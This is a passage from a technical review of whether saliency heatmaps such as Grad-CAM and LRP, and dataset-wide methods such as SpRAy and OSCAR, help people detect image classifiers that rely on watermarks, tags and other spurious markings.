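Grad-CAM helped the most. The unrelated maps didn't help, so the improvement did not come simply from a heatmap making people pay more attention. Grad-CAM's coarse blobs may even have helped here, since they are easy to read and the background is large.

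This task was easier than finding an unsuspected tag. Colin and colleagues chose examples so that half of the network's predictions were wrong, which kept people from succeeding through their own knowledge of dogs and wolves. Participants could tell from these errors that the network was doing something strange, but a developer who looks at images from the original collection sees few such errors. Participants also only had to predict the network's answers, not decide whether it was fit for use.

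None of the heatmaps helped people predict how a network would classify kit foxes and red foxes. With Grad-CAM, people were right 54.1% of the time after the third session, compared with 58.8% without a heatmap. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights an ear, the network could be using its shape, colour or texture. Similarly, if a blur or colour cast covers an object, highlighting the object doesn't show whether the network is using the object or the marking.

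Even clinicians may not act on what a map shows. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with the help of an AI model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. A deliberately biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not prevent the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer looking for faults in the model might do better, because these clinicians were focused on diagnosing patients.

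Favourable opinions of heatmaps are a poor guide to their usefulness. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one study in which 97 participants rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust. In another, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI model and 88.5% with the model and SmoothGrad maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were wrong.

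Most recent user studies have not tested whether people can find a marking they do not already suspect. In an experiment described in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM and three other methods, each beside a masked version of the photograph, and had to name the object. A map can do well on this task by highlighting the object, even if the network used something else. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) is more relevant because its participants had to remove spurious concepts from two models designed to be interpretable. However, the study did not use Grad-CAM, and participants were told that the models used shortcuts and given the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow.

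## Does a bright marking prove that the model relies on it?

A reviewer who notices a bright watermark on a heatmap will probably conclude that the model has learned to use it. Clark and colleagues tested that inference with five attribution methods. Watermarks were almost as bright when they were useless for classification as when the network had learned to associate them with the class. The study did not include Grad-CAM, which should be less prone to this error, though the experimental evidence is mixed.

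### One watermark, three kinds of training

Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 × 128 pixels. Their watermark was a translucent logo with a line of text across the upper part of the picture. They made three versions of the collection:

- **Informative:** the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Uninformative:** it is on half of each class.
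- **Absent:** no photograph has it.

They divided the photographs into training and test sets in five ways and trained five networks with different random starting weights on each division, which gave 25 networks for each version.

The networks trained on the informative version relied on the watermark, as shown by the drop in their AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 on the uninformative test images. The networks trained on the uninformative version scored 0.89 on all three kinds of test set, so the watermark hardly affected how well they ranked the images. The comparison is fair because half of all training images carried the watermark in both versions, but the watermark could be used to predict the class only in the informative version.

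### Measuring how bright the watermark is

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both. They measured the relative importance on the watermark, R, which compares the average attribution of a watermark pixel with the average over the whole image:

R = [(1/|W|) Σᵢ∈W |aᵢ|] / [(1/N) Σᵢ |aᵢ|].

Here |aᵢ| is the absolute attribution at pixel i, averaged over the three colour channels, W is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels, and N is the number of pixels in the image, 16,384. R is 1 if the watermark is, on average, as bright on the map as the rest of the image. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so it receives 24% of the total attribution when R is 2. R would be 8.3 if the map highlighted only the watermark.

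The five methods were integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, deconvolution and Gradient SHAP. LRP-ε adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution is a forerunner of guided backpropagation. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image, so it resembles integrated gradients.

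The table gives the average R for marked dog photographs. The last two columns cover both cat and dog photographs, with and without the watermark. They show how much of the variation in R depends on whether the test image has a watermark, and how much on whether the watermark was informative in training.

| Method | R, informative training | R, uninformative training | R, watermark absent from training | Variation explained by watermark in test image | Variation explained by informative versus uninformative training |
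|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 54% | 3% |

Clark and colleagues summarise the result as an R of about 2 on marked images, regardless of training, but the averages for cats and dogs range from 1.2 to 3.2, and the highest come from networks trained without the watermark. On unmarked copies, R stayed between 1.0 and 1.2. Moving the watermark to a random place in each picture gave similar results.

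The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it pools marked and unmarked copies, and training makes little difference to R on the unmarked ones. The published averages and standard errors allow a rough estimate for marked copies alone. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of 720, the number of test photographs per class, gives the spread between photographs, which can then be compared with the gap between the two groups of networks. By this estimate, informative training explains a little over 10% of the variation for integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, about 16% for LRP-ε and about 20% for LRP-αβ. For deconvolution, it explains about 1% for cats and 25% for dogs. The methods therefore respond to what the network has learned, but too weakly for a viewer to tell from a single map whether the network relies on the watermark.

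### Edges, brightness and inverted colours

Clark and colleagues attribute the brightness of the watermark mainly to salience, or how much it stands out in the picture. To check this, they applied a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and gives a high value where they differ sharply. The filter uses no classifier, yet its R was 1.58 for marked dogs and 1.79 for marked cats, close to the scores of the attribution methods. *XAI-TRIS* (2024), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, found that popular methods often did no better than edge detectors at locating the features that determine the label.

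They also looked for the single pattern that accounted for most of the differences among the maps of all 1,440 marked test images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method and every kind of training.

Another test separated edges from brightness. Image files normally store white as the highest number and black as the lowest. Clark and colleagues reversed this and trained new networks. The reversal preserved the information in the pictures and the sharpness of the edges, and the networks performed almost exactly as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark area now received less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The same happened with integrated gradients, except in networks trained without the watermark, which showed no visible change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more attribution when the watermark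 was present.

The formulas largely explain the reversal. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, which is usually zero. Reversing the pixel values changes a light watermark pixel from 0.9 to 0.1. If the average gradient g keeps its size, the pixel's attribution falls from 0.9g to 0.1g, although nothing has changed in the scene or in what the network can learn from it.

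A second experiment tested a feature that covers the whole picture. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the informative version scored 0.97 on images altered in the same way and 0.64 on the uninformative ones, so they relied heavily on lightness.

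Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more attribution in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. If the maps had reflected what the networks learned, darkening should have mattered as much as lightening, because each indicated its class equally well. Deconvolution came closer to this, giving lightness extra attribution in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for networks trained on the informative version.

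### Suppression

A feature that by itself carries no information about the label can still improve a network's predictions. This is called suppression, and it happens when the network uses the feature to remove noise from a more useful one.

Suppose a translucent watermark covers both an animal and a patch of plain background. The animal patch has brightness A = s + m, where s is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and m is the strength of the watermark, which varies between pictures regardless of class. The background patch has brightness B = m. B alone cannot distinguish cats from dogs, but A − B = s identifies every animal correctly. The best classifier therefore gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. For a dog with m = 3, A contributes 4 to the score and B contributes −3, so a map that ignores signs highlights the background patch three quarters as strongly as the animal patch.

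Whether highlighting B is a mistake depends on what the map is for. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar two-feature example and proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, highlighting B is wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) goes further and argues that methods which highlight suppressors cannot answer questions about confounding, where a marking and a label occur together because of a common cause. Yet changing B alone changes the score, so the network does use B, and the map is correct about the network even though it is misleading about the dataset.

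A model may need no repair even when it uses a watermark that appears bright in the attribution map. Clark and colleagues point out that their networks trained with an uninformative watermark did equally well with and without it. Forcing those networks to ignore the watermark could make them worse at recognising partly covered animals.

Suppression doesn't explain the main result, however. A network can learn to subtract a watermark only if its training images include watermarks, but the watermark was brightest for networks trained on images without any.

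### How far the result reaches

Those brightest watermarks are also the weakest evidence of a false alarm, because the watermark did affect the output of the networks trained without it. These networks did worse on both test sets that contained watermarks, and worst when most of the marked animals were dogs, as one would expect if the watermark pushed pictures slightly towards "cat". A map that highlighted the watermark was therefore showing something that interfered with their predictions, even though they had not learned to connect it with a class.

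The comparison between informative and uninformative training avoids this problem, because the second group's performance hardly changed. AUROC is still an indirect measure, because it depends only on how the images rank. Clark and colleagues do not report how far each image's score moved when they added the watermark, which would have shown directly how much each network relied on it.

Ignoring signs may also have hidden a difference between the networks. Suppose ten watermark pixels each contribute +1 to the dog score in one network, while in another five contribute +1 and five contribute −1. The watermark raises the first network's score by 10 and leaves the second's unchanged, but both maps look the same without the signs. Clark and colleagues removed the signs to get a measure of general importance that did not favour either class. Summing the signed values over the watermark might have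 separated the two groups better.

Clark and colleagues also challenge the usual reading of the horse photographs, in which LRP highlighted a copyright tag. They argue that LRP may have highlighted the tag because it stood out in the image, and that researchers then took the highlighting as proof that LRP reveals what a model has learned.

However, LRP highlighted the tag for only one of the two classifiers in that study. Salience alone cannot explain the difference, because the tag stood out equally in both cases. The test that removed the tag is evidence of reliance regardless of the heatmap.

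Hinns and Martens provide further evidence that LRP responds to training. They made LRP maps for their zebra classifiers on one test set in which every image had the watermark. They then divided each image into 12 segments and ranked the segments from highest to lowest attribution. As the share of training zebras with the watermark rose from about a quarter to 100%, the watermark's average rank moved from about 2.3 to 1.5. However, the watermark already ranked near the top when only about a quarter of the training zebras had it, even though that network did almost as well on unmarked images.

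One could also object that Clark and colleagues used default settings. LRP's results depend heavily on its settings, and its developers have published guidance on choosing them, including *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde and colleagues, 2023) proposes searching for the settings that score best on measures of explanation quality. Clark and colleagues reply that tuning a method to find the right features requires someone to label those features first, which is impossible when the marking is unknown. They also note that their settings for LRP-αβ match those in the horse study's work on ImageNet networks.

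LRP's developers do not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 study. One of them, Klaus-Robert Müller, co-wrote *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which found that various attribution methods could not rule out suppressors in simulated data. According to that paper, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

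### Would Grad-CAM make the same mistake?

Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's activations by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. A conspicuous watermark can produce strong activations, but if the channel that responds to it does not affect the class score, the gradient should be close to zero and so should the product. This argument is based on the formula rather than an experiment, and it has some exceptions.

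Suppose a network with global average pooling has one channel that responds to an animal and another that responds to a watermark in the corner. The watermark channel has an activation of 8 in one cell, and the animal channel has an activation of 2 in each of two cells, with a weight of 1 for "dog". The table leaves out the division by the number of cells, which affects every value equally.

| Watermark channel's weight for "dog" | Its weight for "cat" | Watermark cell on the dog map | Each animal cell on the dog map | Change in dog score minus cat score due to the watermark |
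|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the network ignores the watermark, and the map is dark there no matter how strong the activation is. In the second, the network relies on the watermark, and the map shows this correctly. The third row is a false alarm because the watermark dominates the dog map but raises both scores equally, so it cannot affect the choice between cat and dog. Computing Grad-CAM for the dog score minus the cat score would remove the watermark from the map.

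Channels can also respond to more than one thing. If a channel that detects fine lines helps the network recognise whiskers, it may also respond to lettering, which will then appear on the map. In a network with global average pooling, the lettering does raise the score, so the map is right about the output even if the network never learned to connect lettering with cats. Clark and colleagues' networks have fully connected layers instead, so averaging the gradients could also highlight lettering where it has no effect.

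Suppression can also make Grad-CAM maps misleading. If A and B in the earlier example were activations in different cells, the dog map would show only A, because B lowers the "dog" score. If the weights for "cat" were the opposite, the cat map would show only B, the uninformative patch.

The inverted-colour result is less likely to carry over, because Grad-CAM never multiplies by the pixel values. A network can compensate for reversed colours by changing the signs of its first filters and adjusting their constants. This would leave the later activations, and therefore the Grad-CAM maps, the same apart from small effects at the image's edges. The lightness measure cannot be applied to Grad-CAM, which gives one value for each location rather than separate values for hue, lightness and saturation.

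Any advantage Grad-CAM has may come mostly from working at a late layer. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) found that integrated gradients located the right photograph in a grid about as well as Grad-CAM when they computed both at the last convolutional layer.

### Experiments that include Grad-CAM

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment, which supports this reasoning. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so it gave no information about the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network to guessing but raised the scene network's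 accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects were therefore conspicuous but useless to the scene network, much like a watermark on half the images in each class.

Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks in how brightly it marked the object. Yang and Kim also compared the attribution of the pasted object with that of the background it covered. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the most likely to assign less attribution to the object, which is the correct result for the scene network.

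In another test, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image in one to ten of the scene classes, always including bamboo forests. When up to six classes had the dog, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When seven or more had it, the drop was at most 2 points. The dog's brightness in Grad-CAM maps closely followed these changes, while the other methods' heatmaps changed much less.

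Finally, they adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture barely changed any class score. Most methods, including integrated gradients, gave the area with the dog much more attribution in over 80% of the pictures, but Grad-CAM and plain gradients did not. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' result for integrated gradients and suggests that Grad-CAM is less affected by salience. But the pasted objects were a third to a half the size of the scene, so the test does not show how Grad-CAM handles a thin line of text.

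Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network might ignore a pasted object, even an informative one, because the scene alone is enough to identify the class. This objection is weak against the test with the dog, because Yang and Kim measured the effect of removing the dog.

Grad-CAM did worse in Zhou and colleagues' own experiment. They assigned random labels to bird photographs, then altered every image that had one of the labels by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing its brightness or hue. An accurate network therefore had to use the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. A correct map would put nearly all its attribution on the altered area, but none of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, did so consistently.

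They also varied how visible the alteration was, for example by changing the size of the watermark's lettering. If visibility determined the maps, more visible alterations should have received more attribution, even though every accurate network had to use the alteration. Only SHAP on watermarks showed this trend consistently. This is some evidence that visibility does not determine Grad-CAM's maps, but a method that responds poorly to the alteration in general would also show no trend. Grad-CAM may be such a method, because its attribution did not clearly increase as the networks came to rely more on the alteration during training.

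Birchfield's small demonstration points the other way. For the network trained without the white square, Grad-CAM's brightest point never fell on the square, and adding the square lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 83.5%. But the demonstration did not include a network trained with the square on half of each class, the most important comparison for telling salience from reliance. Running Grad-CAM on Clark and colleagues' informative and uninformative networks would provide that comparison, and their code is public.

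## Does comparing heatmaps across a whole dataset help?

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person who looks at only a few can miss a marking that appears in a fifth of the class's images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the blue padding around aeroplanes, sorts all the heatmaps for a class into groups, so a person needs to look at only a few from each. But SpRAy depends on a contrast between marked and unmarked images, and there may be none if every image in the class has the marking.

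### How SpRAy sorts the maps

SpRAy groups heatmaps rather than photographs because photographs with little in common can still produce maps with the same bright corner. For one class, it works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap of the class score for every image.
2. Shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the later steps and makes them more reliable.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point with links to the maps most like it. A common choice for the strength of a link is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.
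4. Put the strengths in a square table S, with one row and one column per map, and compute L = I − D⁻¹S. D holds the row totals of S on its diagonal, and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per map, that multiplication by L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In these leading eigenvectors, maps with strong links between them have similar numbers.
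6. Cluster the maps by those few numbers and inspect examples from each cluster.

Suppose a class has four maps, two that highlight a tag and two that highlight a horse. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, so each row of S sums to 1.2 (excluding each map's similarity to itself). The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The first eigenvector gives every map the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The second gives 1 to both tag maps and −1 to both horse maps. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, suggests two groups.

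For the real horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape ones, probably because the tag ended up in different places once the maps had the same shape. For the aeroplanes, large eigengaps in the neural network's maps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padding. Padding the photographs in a different way strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed that it relied on the padding.

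The SpRAy experiments described here used LRP or a closely related method. SpRAy could cluster Grad-CAM maps instead, but clustering cannot restore the detail lost in Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

### A score for choosing which classes to inspect

A researcher can examine the eigenvalues of 20 classes by hand, but ImageNet has 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a separability score that ranks the classes automatically. The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis to compare the distance between cluster centres with the scatter of the maps inside each cluster. It is calculated from the eigenvector entries and averaged over several clusterings of the class. A high score means that the maps fall into tight groups that lie far apart, but the reason may simply be that the class contains two kinds of picture.

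They first tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of it, each with about 20% of the images of one digit in a distinctive colour and all other images in white. They then trained a small network on each version. To test whether a network relied on the colour, they coloured every validation image and measured how far accuracy fell below its usual 98–99%.

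| Digit with coloured images | Separability score | Accuracy when every image has the colour | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | High | Below 30% | Reliance that SpRAy detected |
| 2, 4 | Near zero | Reduced, with little or no bias towards the marked digit | Little or no reliance to detect |
| 8 | Near zero | Many images mistaken for 8s | Reliance that SpRAy missed |
| 1 | High | Above 50% | Clear groups despite weaker reliance |

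SpRAy therefore exposed most of the colours the networks had learned, but it missed the 8s, so a low score can be wrong even in a simple dataset. The digit 1 shows that the score does not measure how strongly the network relies on the marking.

In the experiment, Anders and colleagues kept separate attributions for each pixel's red, green and blue values, which helped distinguish a white 3 from a red one. Grad-CAM maps don't contain this colour information.

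On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues applied the score to a VGG-16 network, then manually checked for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of a suspicious feature. In the other two groups, the ranking did little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artifacts. Because the random classes are a fair sample of the dataset, the score seems useful for picking out a few extreme classes but much less useful for sorting the rest. The check also depended on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as an artifact.

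The "laptop" class had the most striking score and contained many nearly identical pictures of a computer-generated laptop on a white background. SpRAy also found a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes, and a group of "stole" images in which the network responded to the heads of shop mannequins. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin-letter watermark also appeared in many other classes.

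Networks did not always rely strongly on an artifact that formed a clear cluster. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 100 of the classes and added the artifacts they found to every validation image. The puzzle-piece pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made accuracy collapse, but the garbage-truck watermark hardly affected accuracy, although the watermark was bright on the maps. They suggest that some of the other small markings had little effect because random cropping during training often cut off image corners.

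### An attempt to repeat the success

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions in 2026. They wanted to label each image as having or lacking the spurious feature, because many methods for correcting a network need these labels. Each of their main datasets had 500 training and validation images per class, of which only 10 broke the link between the feature and the class. They computed the attributions with concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that can follow selected channels, and tried several layers of the network.

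Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. Of the four standard algorithms tried, only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, occasionally gave acceptable results. The suspected cause is the extreme difference in size between the groups. Plotting the maps in two dimensions and drawing the clusters by hand worked much better, and the table gives those results. The true size of each rare group was 10 images.

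| Task and spurious feature | Images assigned to the first class's rare group | Images assigned to the second class's rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square, brightness of the background | 10, of which 100% correct | 11, of which 82% correct |
| Smiling, opacity of a watermark | 30, of which 20% correct | 12, of which 58% correct |
| Cancer metastases, colour cast of the hospital's slides | No usable labels | 11, of which 73% correct |
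| Blond hair, gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |

Only the artificial squares gave consistently good labels. The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's original success was finding a tag in a corner. However, the watermark's opacity varied continuously, so the groups were not cleanly divided, and there were only 10 exceptions to form a cluster.

These results may understate SpRAy's value for finding a marking. Delzer and Bender assigned 30 faces to the rare group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, and only 6 belonged there. That 20% is a poor basis for correcting a network, but it is ten times the 2% expected from picking at random, and an inspector might notice the watermark from six examples.

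However, Delzer and Bender already knew which feature they were looking for. They adjusted the settings and examined many plots until the right groups appeared, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have done the same. Clear heatmaps of faces often failed to produce useful clusters, whereas rougher maps of the squares worked well. Delzer and Bender conclude that for clustering to work, the maps must be consistent within a group and different between groups, but need not be easy for a person to read.

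Other features also interfered with the grouping. A few tissue slides had a black bar across part of the image, and by chance all of them showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the slides by this bar instead of by the hospital's colour cast. On the blond-hair task, it often grouped images by background colour rather than gender. Delzer and Bender call these features distractions, but they may have been real discoveries, since both were apparently associated with a class. Even so, removing the slides with the black bar would not stop the network from relying on the colour cast.

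### When every image carries the marking

Clustering heatmaps can separate marked images from unmarked ones only if the network handles them differently. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) identifies this as an assumption behind a family of methods for detecting spurious samples. The assumption holds well for an animal class with a watermark on 200 of its 1,000 images, because the network can use the watermark in those 200 and must use the animal in the other 800, so the maps form two groups. If all 1,000 images have the watermark, the network can treat every image the same way, and there may be only one group.

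In the four-map example, if all four maps highlighted the tag and every pair had a similarity of 1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33. The jump would come after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. The separability score would probably be low too, so the class for which the model relied most completely on a marking could rank among the least suspicious. This is an inference from how the method works. The horse and digit experiments don't test it, because only about a fifth of the class had the marking in each experiment.

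A fully marked class might still split into groups if the watermark varies in position, as the horse tag did, or in strength, or if the network uses the animal whenever the watermark is hard to see. These groups could draw attention to the watermark. But they would reflect differences among marked images, and a class with an identical stamp in an identical place would have no such differences.

Someone who looked at a single group would still see the watermark, because every map in it would have the same bright corner, which is easier to notice than a corner that is bright in one map out of five. But nothing would direct the inspector to that class. This hardly matters in a dataset with two classes, because a person can look at both, but with 1,000 classes, an inspector who starts with the highest scores may never reach the watermarked class.

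### Averaging the maps

Averaging all the maps of a class requires no unmarked images. It works best when the marking is always in the same place, because its highlights then add up while those on objects whose position varies spread out. Suppose each map is a 7 × 7 grid, with 10% of its brightness on a tag in one corner and 90% on an animal that is equally likely to be in any cell. In a single map, the animal is far brighter than the tag. In the average of many maps, the tag's cell has 10% + 90%/49, or 11.8%, of the brightness, and every other cell has 1.8%. If the tag is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, each corner gets 4.3%. If it is equally likely to be in any cell, the average is uniform and doesn't reveal the tag.

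*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes an object detector trained on photographs in which every fire hydrant had a blue dot at the top left corner of its bounding box. The average map for fire hydrants had a conspicuous bright spot at the top left. Because the dot was always in the same place relative to the hydrant, its highlights could add up in the average even though hydrants appear in different parts of a photograph. The maps came from the paper's own method, D-RISE, which doesn't need access to the network's internals. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM.

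Another way to combine maps is to count where their brightest points fall. In Birchfield's small demonstration, Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the white square in every marked image, so the pattern would be hard to miss in such a count. Counting would be less reliable for a tag that contributes to the prediction but is never the brightest part of the map.

Photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the picture. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average map only showed that the centre of the picture was important. In that map, a stamp in the centre of every ship photograph would be hard to distinguish from the ships.

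Medical images are easier to average because researchers can align them first. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes warping the LRP maps of brain scans to a standard brain, so that each position corresponds to the same anatomical structure in every patient. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes clustering the maps and averaging within each cluster, which prevents different patterns from blurring together. But alignment can scatter a marking that isn't part of the patient's body. If a scanner prints a label in the same corner of every image, warping the images to match the anatomy moves the label to a different place in each.

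For markings that change position, Hinns and Martens combined the maps by type of segment instead of by location. The zebra watermark's rank among the segments did not depend on which corner it was in, and it stayed near the top when every training zebra had a watermark. The method can therefore reveal that a model relies on a marking shared by the whole class, provided the marking is first isolated as its own segment, which is hard to do when the marking is unknown.

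### Bringing in other images

A bright edge in one class's average map might come from a border in the photographs, or it might be a general feature of the network's maps. Comparing classes can help distinguish the two. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes classifiers designed for quantum and optical hardware, whose scores divide exactly among the parts of an image. In the leopard maps, evidence ran along the top edge of the picture, where many of the photographs apparently had a dark frame. In the training images, the outer border held a median of 98% of the net evidence for "leopard". The next highest class was the hawksbill turtle, at 45%.

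Without the comparison, a developer might take the hawksbill figure of 45% as proof of a frame. In the leopard case, however, the researchers measured the border because they had already seen something suspicious there. Someone with no such suspicion would have to compare the classes at every position. That is feasible for fixed positions, but the more comparisons one makes, the more classes will stand out by chance.

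Clustering several classes together is another option. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes programs for SpRAy that usually analyse one class but can analyse any set of images. If the photos of cartons, lamps and shoes all came from one supplier and had its name in the corner, their maps might form a single cluster, and a cluster spanning three classes would be surprising enough to investigate. Pooling is less helpful when only one class has the marking. Zebras with watermarks would probably cluster separately from unmarked horses, but so might zebras without watermarks, because a network can look for stripes in one class and something else in the other. The cluster would match the class label, so a person would have to examine its maps to learn anything new.

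A better comparison for a fully marked class is with images of the same class from another source. Adding 250 unmarked zebras to 1,000 marked ones would leave 20% of the images without the watermark, and the maps could again form two groups. But the two sources will usually differ in other ways, such as the camera or the background, so the clusters might reflect those differences instead of the watermark. A developer should also measure the model's accuracy on the new images before making any maps, which can then help explain any failures.

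### Comparing rankings between networks

The most elaborate use of combined Grad-CAM maps is OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. It compares three networks:

- **The test network**, which the developer wants to check.
- **A balanced baseline**, trained on the same task with data in which the suspected feature is about equally common in every class.
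- **A feature network**, trained on the balanced data to recognise the suspected feature itself.

If the test network relies on the feature, it should use the same parts of the image as the feature network. OSCAR computes Grad-CAM maps at the final convolutional block of each network, divides every map into regions and averages the brightness in each region. It ranks the regions within each image from most to least important and takes each region's median rank over the test set. Using ranks removes differences in overall brightness between maps.

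Two networks may agree simply because both need the same part of the image for legitimate reasons. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which measures how far the test network and the feature network agree after removing whatever the baseline's ranking can explain. If T, F and B stand for the three rankings and r for an ordinary correlation, it equals

(r(T,F) − r(T,B) · r(F,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(F,B)²)).

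Suppose the test network's ranking correlates with the baseline's at 0.6, and the feature network's ranking correlates with the baseline's at 0.5. If the test and feature networks' rankings correlate with each other at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72, so they share a good deal that the baseline lacks. If they correlate at 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the baseline accounts for all of their correlation. OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the result.

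Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR with a person's sex as the suspected feature. Networks learned to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, and only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. With Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlations were 0.96 to 0.97 for ResNet-50 and 0.85 to 0.86 for InceptionV3. A similar imbalance in chest X-rays gave values from 0.76 to 0.92, and brain scans gave 0.89. The partial correlation fell as the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the training data, becoming negative for hair colour and moving towards zero for the X-rays. This fall is the best evidence for the method, since a measure that was high for every network would be useless. The results changed little when the researchers retrained the networks with different random starting weights.

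The statistical tests deserve more caution. One of them shuffles the regions to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a high correlation. ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells for images of this size, but some of the analyses divided the enlarged map into 256 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore get their values from the same few cells, and shuffling them as if they were independent can make a result look more certain than it is. Achara and colleagues also resampled the images, which avoids this particular problem.

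OSCAR assumes that the images are roughly aligned, so a watermark that appears in different corners could weaken the correlation. OSCAR can locate features that people cannot see, but the developer still has to specify the feature and label the images by it. To adapt it to a watermark, the developer would have to train the feature network to tell marked images from unmarked ones. Achara and colleagues did not test this, though a stamp in a fixed corner should be easier to detect than sex.

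For a fully marked class, the main obstacle is building the balanced baseline. Even for hair colour, Achara and colleagues could find only 1,374 blond men for training, compared with 2,500 images in each other group. If every zebra photograph has a watermark, the dataset contains no unmarked zebras. The developer would have to collect some elsewhere, erase the watermark from existing photographs, or add it to the other classes.

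## Do analyses of intermediate layers find more?

VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, which Grad-CAM combines into one map. It normally doesn't use the thousands of channels in earlier layers. Methods that examine the activations in these layers in more detail can distinguish lettering from the object underneath it, and one of them uncovered watermarks in several ImageNet classes at once. But a person still has to recognise the marking, and in the only study below that directly compares such a method with Grad-CAM, participants were told what to look for.

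### Outliers in the raw activations

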